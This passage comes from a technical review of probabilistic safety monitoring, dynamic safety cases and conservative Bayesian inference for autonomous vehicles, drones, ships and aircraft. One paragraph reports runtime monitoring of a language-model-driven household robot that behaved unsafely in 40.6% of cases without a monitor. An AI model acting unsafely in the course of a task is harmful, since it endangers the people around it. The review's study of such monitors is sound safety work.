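A Bayesian network can include more kinds of influence than a single chain of events. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive part of their network for the self-parking car from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, into the events that could cause it. Each event becomes a node. Where several events must all happen, the network multiplies their probabilities, which again assumes that the events are independent.

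Domain experts fill in the initial tables, and engineers can later refine them with simulation data. During a drive, the network takes in driving conditions but no constraint-violation flags, so a near miss would not change the estimate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in a driving simulator while the weather changed, but they report no comparison between its confidence scores and the detector's actual errors.

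Simulation data need checking too. In the same paper, a program derived the limits of safe operation from simulated drives. One of the resulting rules excludes speeds above 44 km/h, but another allows speeds above 57 km/h in some of the same light and weather.

*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for autonomous ships that uses distance and time to closest approach, the two quantities behind the threat flag, directly as evidence. It divides distances up to 100 m and times up to 120 seconds into five bands each. Its network also takes in relative speed, water depth, distance to shore and other traffic, and returns probabilities for how severe a collision or grounding would be.

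The planner uses the network to estimate the risk at many points along possible routes, given the ship's heading and predicted arrival time at each point, and rejects any stretch where the risk is too high. When several ships are nearby, it considers only the one predicted to pass closest. It could therefore ignore a ship due to pass at 30 m in 20 seconds because another is due to pass at 25 m in two minutes. The predictions assume that the other ships hold their course and speed.

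Gezer and colleagues set the probability tables themselves. For each node, they chose how strongly each influence should count and how much uncertainty to allow, and a formula generated the probabilities. They say that they didn't calibrate the network to accident data and that its outputs are only for comparing one place with another. They set the planner to accept a risk index of up to 0.15 at any point on the route, on a scale where a certain catastrophe scores 1. Taken literally, that limit would permit a 15% chance of a catastrophic collision at a single point. An operator can use the index to choose the better of two channels, but can't compare it with a target level of safety.

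### Confidence in design assumptions

Engineers sometimes have a mathematical proof that a system is safe under certain assumptions. Ruchkin and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions instead of estimating danger directly. If the proof is correct and covers the whole mission, the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. It may also be safe when some of them fail, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

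For an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline, they list six assumptions:

1. The vehicle started from a state that the proof covers.
2. It responds to commands as the model predicts.
3. Its error in measuring the distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
4. Its error in locating the pipeline is within a limit.
5. It misses no obstacles.
6. It reports no obstacles that aren't there.

Requiring all six at every moment would be too strict. While the vehicle reports no obstacle, it can't be reporting a false one, and its distance measurements don't affect its steering, so the third and sixth assumptions drop out. While it does report an obstacle, the fifth drops out. (The formula in the paper swaps the fifth and sixth, contrary to the explanation beside it.)

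If each assumption has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the six is false is at most 12%, however the assumptions depend on one another. With only four assumptions, the limit is 8%, so the guaranteed confidence rises from 88% to 92%.

A low value means that the proof may no longer apply, not that an accident is close. The bound also depends on how reliable the monitors are. In a later paper, Ruchkin and colleagues compare ReSonAte with their own method for learning how monitors and assumptions vary together. Such a method needs either data that record all the monitors at once or strong assumptions of independence.

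### Markov chains learned from recorded runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, present a monitor that learns its model from recordings of the system in operation. They designed it for agents driven by language models, but also tested it in simulation on Apollo, a self-driving system. The monitor describes each moment by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the light is red, whether the car is stopped and whether it is in "critical proximity". It counts how often one combination of facts follows another, and uses these counts to calculate the probability that the car will never break a given rule. It raises an alarm when that probability falls below a threshold. Unlike a filter, it treats the facts as known, so it makes no allowance for a false proximity flag.

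Three of the seven test scenarios used a rule that a car in critical proximity at a red light must stop within two control cycles. At a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came 13.41, 0.01 and 6.22 seconds before the violation, so violations of the same rule can be easy or nearly impossible to predict, depending on the traffic. Across all seven scenarios, the warning times at this threshold ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and three were under a second.

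At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in safe runs, but it raised an alarm only when it estimated the chance of a violation at above 70%. The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, which raised false alarms in every safe run. The length of that warning is weak evidence that the monitor can predict violations, because a monitor that always sounds an alarm would also give long warnings.

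Wang and colleagues also compare their monitor with an earlier one, REDriver, which measures how far a car is from breaking a rule. At its most sensitive setting, REDriver warned earlier than their monitor set to 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. They give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it is hard to say which is better.

Tests with a simulated household robot show that a sensitive threshold can sharply reduce the number of tasks completed. Without a monitor, the robot's language model behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also cut completed tasks to 10.4%. When the model was instead told about the risk and allowed to choose again, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of cases and completed 47.7% of its tasks.

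### Checking the estimates

An estimate is calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Few of these models have passed a direct test of this:

| Approach | Needed beforehand | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval hidden Markov monitor | States, possible transitions, simulated runs | Against an ideal monitor in benchmark models |
| ReSonAte | Threats, barriers, failure tables from simulation | Against collisions in simulated driving |
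| Valet-parking network | Fault tree, experts' tables | No check reported |
| Vessel planner | Hazards, weights chosen by its developers | No calibration to accident data |
| Confidence composition | A proof, its assumptions, a monitor for each | Against the frequency of safe outcomes in simulation |
| ProbGuard | Yes-or-no facts, permitted transitions, recorded runs | Warning times and false alarms |

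ProbGuard's tests are useful, but they can't show whether its risk estimates are accurate. In one left-turn scenario, the monitor estimated the collision risk at 47% when the way was clear and 57% when another vehicle was ahead. Wang and colleagues call such explanations well calibrated, but a monitor that reported 20% and 30% might have given its warnings in the same order.

ReSonAte's check is more direct, but it was done on a car that crashed almost once a minute. Agreement at that rate is weak evidence about a car that crashes once in a million minutes. Testing such a low estimate would take nearly two years of continuous driving for each expected crash. Engineers can check predictions of breaches much sooner because breaches are more common, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the drone's evasive manoeuvres.

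### Outside the calibration data

Every model here keeps using the numbers engineers estimated under one set of conditions, even when conditions change. The drone's proximity flag detects only 68% of breaches in fog. If the drone flew into fog, a filter still set to 95% would give 0.034 after the flag and the silent step, instead of the correct 0.15. The filter would underestimate the risk because it would count the silence as much stronger evidence of safety than it was.

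ReSonAte has some protection because one of its inputs measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and this input detected unusually bright scenes well. But the curve that converts unfamiliarity into a chance of failure also came from simulation, and a new kind of image might get the same unfamiliarity score as a simulated one but impair the driving far more. The confidence monitors of Ruchkin and colleagues should report low confidence when murky water spoils the sonar, if they detect the problem, but they would miss the failure of an assumption that nobody had listed.

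Rare situations cause a related problem. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario, but by their own analysis they needed 185 to 1,016 to put the estimated probability within 10 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. For the household robot, they gave every permitted transition a small probability even if it had never occurred. For the car, their guarantee would have required far too much data if they had done this, so they used the raw frequencies. This treats any transition absent from the recordings as impossible, although an event that never happens in 30 runs could still have a nearly 10% chance of happening in each run.

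Interval models handle this better because their ranges stay wide where data are scarce. In a test of situations that almost never occurred in training, monitors that used single probabilities sometimes rated high-risk sequences as low-risk, while interval monitors overestimated the risk. Intervals help less when the model lacks a relevant variable. When the researchers withheld some variables from a model of the board game snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk in a significant number of sequences, though fewer than the single-probability monitor did.

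## Updating the safety case from violation counts across missions

A risk estimate made in flight is of little use once the drone has landed, but the flags and barrier failures it recorded are still useful. Between missions, engineers can count these records and use the counts to revise the figures that the safety case relies on, such as how often a barrier fails.

### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed revising safety cases in this way in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. They wanted operators to act on signs of rising risk before an accident. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney agrees that a safety case has traditionally been "a static thing", though he thinks it unfair to say, as a common complaint does, that companies get one approved and then forget about it. He wants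 engineers to update it as they learn more about the hazards and how well the safety measures work.

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) regularly revise the risk model underneath the safety argument, meaning the probabilities attached to threats and barriers. They advise against updating the argument itself often, because they consider an argument that needs rewriting after operation to have been invalid from the start.

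Their simplest rule uses only counts. If a threat arose in m of N past missions, its estimated rate is m/N, and engineers should expect about k·m/N occurrences in the next k missions. If the new count is higher than expected, they add the new missions to the old ones and recalculate the rate. Otherwise, they leave it unchanged. For example, if a threat arose in 10 of 200 missions, engineers expect 5 occurrences in the next 100. If they see 9, the estimate rises from 5% to 19/300, or 6.3%. If they see only 2, it stays at 5%.

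This rule never lowers the estimate after a low count. Even if the true rate stayed at 5%, chance alone would push the count above 5 in about 38% of such periods, so the estimate would tend to rise over time. The error is on the safe side, but it makes the estimate a poor indicator of whether anything has got worse.

Denney and colleagues recommend stopping operation if the revised risk exceeds the target level of safety. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, the operator can strengthen a barrier or accept the increase. Few operators seem to use safety cases this way yet. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) describe practical applications of dynamic safety cases as still scarce in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people.

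### The taxiing example

The standard tool for this kind of revision is the Beta-binomial update, which adds s new successes to α and f new failures to β. The new mean is

(α + s) / (α + β + s + f)

The prior therefore counts as α + β earlier trials, and the new mean is an average of the old mean and the new success rate, weighted by the number of trials behind each.

Denney and Pai give illustrative figures for the barrier that disengages the taxiing aircraft's camera system. After 32 tests, the belief about the barrier's success rate was Beta(24, 8). The operator then let the barrier act later than the safety case specified, and in 10 operations at dusk on a wet runway it violated the original requirement 4 times. These operations changed the belief to Beta(30, 12). The barrier succeeded in 60% of them, but the mean fell only from 0.75 to 0.714 because the 32 tests outweigh the 10 operations.

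The barrier is needed only when something goes wrong, such as when the camera can't see the runway markings. The prior for obscured markings is Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 5%. Denney and Pai reason that the markings must have been obscured on the 4 occasions when the barrier failed, which updates the distribution to Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 6.7%.

Putting both revised figures into the bow-tie model raises the estimated probability of a runway overrun from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 operations. The risk ratio, which is the revised probability divided by the approved baseline, is therefore 1.49. The risk is still "low" on the five-by-five risk matrix that aviation uses, which is too coarse to show the increase captured by the ratio.

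Most of the increase comes from the higher estimated frequency of obscured markings, although Denney and Pai present it as the effect of relaxing the barrier. That frequency rose by a third, while the barrier's estimated failure probability rose by a seventh, from 0.25 to 0.286. Denney and Pai distinguish changes inside the system from drift in its operating environment, and by that distinction most of the increase comes from the environment.

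The Beta update does not detect when observations conflict with the prior. Here, the prior gave 4 or more occurrences in 10 operations a probability of only about 1 in 600. The markings show 4, which suggests that the prior was wrong or that the barrier sometimes failed for another reason. The update just takes a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, so the 40% that the operator saw becomes an estimate of 6.7%.

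For the barrier, Denney and Pai set an alarm, an indicator that permits at most 2 failures in 10 operations, and the 4 failures violate it. But a barrier that still worked 75% of the time, as in the tests, would violate the indicator in 47% of 10-operation periods and fail 4 or more times in 22% of them. With so few operations, the violation justifies little more than examining the barrier.

### Demands and operations

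The example's two updates are inconsistent. The barrier update counts all 6 operations without a failed disengagement as successes, but the threat update is based on the markings being obscured only 4 times. If that is right, the barrier wasn't needed in the other 6 operations, so they can't show that it worked. It failed on all 4 demands, which gives Beta(24, 12) and a mean of 0.667.

Alternatively, the markings may have been obscured in all 10 operations. Then the barrier did succeed 6 times, but the threat was much more frequent than the example assumes, at Beta(20, 190). Either way, the risk is higher than the published figure:

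| Assumption | Probability of obscured markings | Barrier's failure probability | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denney and Pai's calculation | 0.067 | 0.286 | 1.49 |
| 4 demands, all failures | 0.067 | 0.333 | About 1.7 |
| 10 demands, 4 failures | 0.095 | 0.286 | About 2.1 |

The last two ratios are rough estimates that keep the rest of the risk model fixed.

With 10 operations the mistake is small, but it grows with the record. Suppose the aircraft completes 1,000 operations in which the markings are perfectly visible. Counting each as a success would turn Beta(24, 8) into Beta(1024, 8), a success probability of 99.2%, for a barrier that nothing had called on since the tests. To avoid this, the operator has to record every demand, including those that the barrier handled without trouble. These are easy to overlook because nothing happened. (The counts also need correcting for the monitor's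 own false alarms and misses, like any count of flags.)

### The baseline and the target

A risk ratio is reassuring only if the baseline risk is acceptable. In the example, the approved baseline of 1.60 overruns in 100,000 exceeds the indicator's limit of one in 100,000 for the dusk conditions, even before anything is relaxed. Averaged over all operations, this baseline contributes 1.6 overruns per million, so the dusk conditions alone would exceed the overall target of one per million.

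Denney and Pai assume that the baseline meets the target. This slip doesn't affect the method, because the numbers are only illustrations, but it shows how a risk ratio can be misleading. If the operator had changed nothing and the record had matched expectations, the ratio would have stayed at 1 while the aircraft remained above its target.

Ratios are still useful because, as Denney and Pai acknowledge, absolute estimates of very rare events are hard to believe. If the model overstates every overrun probability by a factor of five, dividing one estimate by another cancels the error. An operator probably needs to compare estimates with both the baseline, to notice change, and the target, to decide whether to keep operating.

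In the example's second relaxation, the operator accepts larger deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking also starts later and its estimated success probability falls to 0.96. The estimated overrun probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which moves it from "low" to "medium" in the risk matrix. Denney and Pai give the risk ratio as about 10, which is relative to the estimate after the first relaxation. Relative to the baseline of 1.60 in 100,000, the ratio is 15.

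### Practical drift

At 24 overruns in 100,000 operations, the aircraft would have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an overrun, compared with 98% at the original baseline. An operator who looked only at accidents would therefore learn very little from a clean record, even though the estimated risk had risen fifteenfold.

Practical drift develops easily under these conditions. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018) takes the idea from Scott Snook, who theorized that every system drifts from its original design once in use, however careful the design was. Technology behaves differently than its designers predicted, and some procedures can't be followed under certain conditions. People keep the system running with workarounds, which can bypass the safety controls. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding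 traffic when that is above the limit. Doing so is generally riskier, though not always unsafe, and the drivers don't think of themselves as undermining safety.

The *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* recommends monitoring safety performance indicators to expose drift, preferably soon after deployment, when it is easiest to correct. The indicators can expose drift only if they keep using the original threshold. If 3 of the 4 late disengagements fell within the operator's relaxed limit, counting against that limit would give 1 failure in 10 operations, and the belief would become Beta(33, 9), with a mean of 0.786. The barrier would seem to have improved since the tests even though the operator had weakened it.

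However, counting violations against the original threshold can overstate the danger. The risk model treats each violation as a barrier that gave no protection, but a camera system that disengages two seconds late has still disengaged. If the original limit included a generous margin, the aircraft may be almost as safe as before, and the risk ratios of 1.49 and 15 may be too high. The count is still good evidence that operation has departed from the approved design. Denney and Pai accept that an operator can sometimes legitimately relax a safety measure. They list identifying such measures as a requirement for dynamic assurance, but leave it to future work.

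Another problem is that the update combines 32 tests of the barrier as designed with 10 operations of the relaxed barrier. The resulting Beta(30, 12) describes neither barrier, because it assumes that the success probability never changed. The old tests also dilute the evidence of drift, so more thorough testing before deployment would make the drift harder to see. If engineers had run 3,200 tests with 800 failures, the same 4 violations in 10 operations would have moved the mean only from 0.7500 to 0.7495.

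The remedy is to compare the periods before merging them. Denney and Pai suggest calculating the risk ratio at regular intervals and fitting a straight line whose slope shows the direction and speed of the change. If each ratio includes all past data, the line will respond slowly to recent changes. Ratios calculated from each period's own counts respond faster but fluctuate more when the counts are small.

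### One failure rate for every condition

A success probability can also vary with the weather, even if the system doesn't change. CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, therefore divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and assumes that the success rate is roughly constant within each one. The overall rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

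A car's situation may be uncertain, so CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the car is 80% likely to be in clear weather and 20% likely to be in fog when the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record.

This fractional update is simple, but it only approximates Bayes' rule because it ignores the evidence a miss gives about the weather. Suppose the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog. After a miss, the probability of fog rises from 20% to about 35%, so the fog record should gain 0.35 of a failure. Ignoring this makes the situations look more alike than they are.

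Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS in a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but stayed more uncertain for rarer situations. But the simulation always revealed the true situation, so it didn't test the fractional update.

They then trained an object detector on images from Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of driving scenes. They measured its recall, which is the share of people in the images that it detected:

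| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. The raw recall is 0.227, and the estimate of 0.25 includes a prior equivalent to one success and one failure. This poor result is almost invisible in the pooled recall, which would still round to 0.653 if the detector had missed all 22.

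Twenty-two observations are few, but they are enough to show a real difference if they are independent. The 95% interval for recall in fog runs from 0.10 to 0.44, well below the pooled value. But their independence is doubtful, because several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, and one dense patch of fog could then account for many of the misses. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, and note that the method counts missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing one right in front of the car.

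The pooled recall is correct for the mix of conditions in the images, and CUBICS gives the same overall figure when it uses that mix as its weights. If a car instead met half its pedestrians on clear days and half in fog at dawn or dusk, its expected recall would be about 0.45, which cannot be calculated from a pooled record.

Herd and colleagues also tested how much the prior matters by varying its mean from 0.1 to 0.9. On clear days, with 4,242 people, the estimated recall stayed at 0.650. In fog, it rose from 0.217 to 0.283. This was a weak test, because the prior counted only as much as two observations, compared with 32 in the taxiing example. A prior of that greater weight with a mean of 0.65, perhaps taken from clear days, would have put the recall in fog at 0.48 and hidden much of the problem. Where data are scarce and the prior is hard to defend, conservative Bayesian inference is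 an alternative. It gives the worst conclusion that fits the few prior beliefs one can justify.

To test the effect of misjudging the context, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day observations into the record for another situation. The results for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately. For fog at dawn, even a small transfer had a visible effect. They conclude that such mistakes blur the differences between situations but don't lead to overconfidence.

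That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own measure of uncertainty. CUBICS expresses each belief in Subjective Logic, a calculus with an explicit value for uncertainty, which here equals 2/(n + 2) for n observations. This value falls with every added observation, including wrongly assigned ones. Moving a tenth of the clear-day observations into the fog record would raise the estimated recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.63 and cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.0045. An engineer would then judge the detector mediocre in fog rather than poor, and would have more confidence in that judgment.

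Dividing the record more finely reveals more weaknesses but leaves less data for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 situations, so 10,000 encounters would supply about ten per situation, and many situations would have none. The image set contained a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. CUBICS estimates the recall there at 0.33, a figure that comes mostly from the prior. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which would let similar situations share data, but they haven't built one yet. Dividing the record also doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to include.

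### Old counts after a software update

CUBICS gives every past observation the same weight, however old it is. Herd and colleagues warn that this can produce overconfident estimates that no longer describe the current system. The problem is clearest after a software update, because the old counts come from a different version of the system.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) addresses the same problem for engineered products. It treats a product's reliability as a function of factors including its design, use and maintenance. Old data describe reliability under the old values of these factors. Using them in Bayes' rule as if they described the new product artificially reduces the variance and makes engineers overconfident. The paper recommends estimating how much changes in these factors have altered reliability. Only experts can judge this, and their uncertainty about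 it will often outweigh the old data.

In an invented example, the drone's old software had 20 breaches in 20,000 encounters, and the new version has 8 in its first 2,000. The estimated breach rate depends heavily on the treatment of the old record:

| Treatment of the old record | Breaches | Encounters | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 28 | 22,000 | 0.13% |
| Count it at a tenth of its weight | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |
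| Discard it | 8 | 2,000 | 0.40% |

Giving the old version's record full weight almost hides a fourfold increase in the breach rate. At the old rate, the new version would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of 8 or more breaches, so the two records clearly shouldn't be merged here. When the new version has flown only 50 times, the data can't show whether to merge them, and someone has to choose how much weight to give the old record. Reducing that weight makes the old average less certain but doesn't change it. If engineers expect an update to make the drone less cautious around other aircraft, they should also raise the expected breach rate.

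An update rarely affects the whole system, so some of the old violation counts may still be usable. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose starting with an impact analysis that sorts the safety case's claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then produce new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, considering each claim's importance and the cost of the evidence. So far, they have put only the design stage of their framework into practice, for an inspection robot in a nuclear store.

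For the taxiing aircraft, a new version of the camera software would clearly invalidate the counts of how often the aircraft strays from the centreline. The emergency braking record should count as uncertain until engineers have tested the brakes together with the new camera software, even though the braking software has not changed. In the driving simulations of Terrosi and colleagues, an unchanged safety monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes as the network it supervised improved.

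## Conservative conclusions from a record with few or no failures

After an update, the drone's new software starts with an empty record. If the software is good, its first thousand encounters may contain no breach, and the operator has to decide how strongly that record supports a claim of safety. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is designed for such records.

### Why the prior matters so much

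The Beta-binomial update works on a clean record, but its answer depends heavily on the prior. This table shows the estimated breach rate under three priors, for two invented records:

| Prior | No breaches in 1,000 encounters | 100 breaches in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 100 breaches, but with none, the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. The third prior doesn't even look optimistic, since its mean breach rate before the first flight is 1%.

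*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) objects that people often choose such curves because they look plausible or make the mathematics easy. The curve then contains assumptions that nobody can justify, and with few or no failures those assumptions decide the result. An assessor (the person judging the evidence) can more easily defend a single statement based on how similar projects turned out, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim once the evidence is in.

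### A record with no failures

Let X be the unknown probability of failure per trial, where a trial could be an encounter, a mile or a decision. The developers aimed for a failure probability of at most t, and the assessor has prior confidence a that they achieved it. The safety claim requires only that X is at most b, where b is larger than t.

If trials are independent and X stays constant, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − X)ⁿ, which falls as X rises. To find the worst prior, take the two parts of the belief separately. The part that says the system met its target, with weight a, supports the claim least if it sits exactly at t, where a clean record is least probable. The remaining 1 − a does the most damage just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as probable as a false claim allows. Bayes' rule then gives

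worst-case confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the drone's assessor is 90% confident that the breach probability is at most 0.0001 per encounter, and the claim is that it is at most 0.001. The worst-case confidence reaches 95% after about 830 clean encounters. A classical test, which uses no prior, needs about 2,995. (Classical confidence means something different: a system with a breach probability above 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.)

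Most of the confidence comes from the prior. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the 830 encounters only have to multiply the odds by 2.1. With a prior confidence of 80%, the drone would need 1,731 clean encounters, and with 50% it would need 3,270, which is more than the classical test requires.

The 830 encounters must be free of breaches, not just of flags. If the proximity flag detects 95% of breaches and someone removes the false alarms, the required number of encounters rises from 830 to about 874. This correction is small, but it requires a known detection rate.

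The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against reusing the worst prior for one quantity when estimating another. After 10 clean encounters, for example, the drone's expected breach rate is about 0.0002 under the prior behind the formula above, but about 0.004, or about 20 times as much, under another prior that fits the same 90% belief.

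### Road testing

Earlier versions of CBI, for systems such as nuclear plant protection, covered only records without failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues extended the method to records with a few failures and applied it to self-driving cars. They compared it with the classical statistics used in a widely cited RAND Corporation study.

The claim was that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The developers' target was a car 100 times safer than that. The number of fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence was:

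| Method | Prior confidence in the target | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | None | 275 million |
| CBI | 90% | 69 million |
| CBI | 10% | 476 million |

By the same formula, CBI needs fewer miles than the classical test only if the prior confidence is above about 49%. A prior confidence of 90% that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is high before any road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. But the protection such a subsystem provides also depends on the driving software it supervises.

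No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the target, because all of the belief that the system meets the target might be concentrated exactly at the target. The method is more practical for looser requirements. The drone's figures of 0.0001 and 0.001 are the same ones Zhao and colleagues use for vehicles in restricted places such as farms and industrial sites.

Their 2020 paper also examines how far a clean record in one city supports a safety claim in another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. If the assessor is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million more miles, and if 80% certain, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed in the first city because the assessor had a direct 90%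 belief that the car met its target there, but for the second city has only the weaker belief that it is probably no more dangerous.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no worse, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less.

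### Releasing a fleet in stages

Most developers can't drive hundreds of millions of test miles, but a regulator deciding whether to allow another six months of operation doesn't need a claim about the car's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) made the same point about new aircraft, proposing that tests before certification only need to justify the first six months of operation with a few aircraft. Those months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

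Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out the mathematics and called the process "confidence bootstrapping". In the simplest version, the assessor has some prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults, and CBI gives the lowest probability that the next stretch of operation will pass without a mishap. With a prior confidence of 92%, a clean record of any length supports 95% confidence in a mishap-free period five times as long. The worst case is a faulty system that had roughly a 30% chance of failing during the completed period, because a more dangerous system would probably have failed by now and a less dangerous one would be less likely to fail soon.

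With a fleet of constant size, two months without a failure therefore justify operating for the next ten. A growing fleet reaches the permitted distance sooner. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, so the period covered is only √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 times the time elapsed. Bishop and colleagues suggest that operators raise production in steps when the remaining period gets too short.

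A belief in zero faults is plausible for a driverless truck in a mine, with a simple monitor and few surprises, but a single mishap destroys all confidence based on it. For a car on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace it with a belief that the failure probability is below some small bound. This works only for short periods. If the bound were 1 in 1,000, the rate used in the method would stay at 1 in 1,000 even after a billion failure-free trials, which they consider neither useful nor credible. The developers would need other evidence to justify a smaller bound.

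### After the first failure

In the version of CBI for road testing, confidence can recover after a failure, but slowly. With one failure in n trials, the probability of the record is proportional to X(1 − X)ⁿ⁻¹, which is tiny when X is tiny. The worst prior therefore places the probability that the car meets its target at the lowest failure rate considered possible, instead of at the target itself. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ fatalities per mile, since a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is. A car that safe would almost certainly not have crashed, so under this prior the crash is strong evidence against the car meeting its target.

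By the formula, a car that had a fatal crash after 69 million clean miles would need about 1.5 billion more to restore 95% confidence in the same claim. It would need 2.1 billion if the floor were a thousand times lower, and no number of miles would be enough if the floor were zero.

### Failures of an unknown type

Salako and Muhammad found that the conclusions also depend on whether the record includes the type of each failure. Their monitor, which allows a car's manoeuvres or intervenes, can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The claim concerns the total probability of failure per decision, and the assessor is 90% confident that this total is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.

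Their four theorems cover the combinations of two conditions. The log may or may not give the type of each failure, and the assessor may be able to justify a floor for each type or only for the total. While the record is clean, all four give the same confidence. The table shows what happens if the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions:

| Theorem | Failure types in the log | Floor | Further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence |
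|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Total only | About 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | No | Each type | About 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | Yes | Total only | No number is enough |
| 4 | Yes | Each type | About 10¹³ |

If 10,000 cars each made ten decisions a second without a break, they would make 10¹⁰ decisions in just over a day and 10¹³ in about three years.

Suppose the failure was a false alarm. Without that label, the assessor knows only that a monitor with a total failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ failed once in nearly 10¹² decisions, which is no surprise. With the label, the assessor can hold a more sceptical belief, that if the monitor met its target, nearly all its failures would be misses and false alarms would be as rare as the floor allows. Salako and Muhammad put the floor for each type of failure at 10⁻¹⁵, so even one false alarm would be surprising and would suggest that the monitor had missed its target. Theorem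 3 has no separate floor for false alarms, so the assessor could have believed that a good monitor never raises one. A single false alarm then permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero.

The gap between Theorems 2 and 4 depends on the length of the record. By the same formulas, a monitor that failed after 69 million clean decisions would need about another 1.42 billion under Theorem 2 and 1.50 billion under Theorem 4, a difference of 6%. The gap reaches a factor of a thousand only when the record is long enough to support a claim very close to the target. Theorem 3 rules out recovery however short the record is.

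Using CBI on the total may not give a conservative result when the labels are missing. CBI guarantees the worst answer only among priors combined with the same data and the same statistical model. For any given prior, the confidence without labels is a weighted average of the confidence under each possible labelling, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The analysis without labels is therefore optimistic when the actual labels are the unfavourable ones.

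As a safeguard, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of failure types and report the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. This restores the guarantee, but it gives zero confidence unless the assessor can justify a floor for each type. Published tests of pedestrian detectors offer some support for such floors, because even the best detectors keep making errors, but they can't show whether the right floor is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁸. An assessor unwilling to rule out lower values has to reduce the floor, possibly to zero, and then confidence can't recover.

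### When outcomes may be correlated

All these results assume that successive outcomes are independent, which also determines the effective number of readings in a record. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) was the first paper to include doubt about this assumption in CBI. It uses the same model of clustered failures, in which Λ is the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

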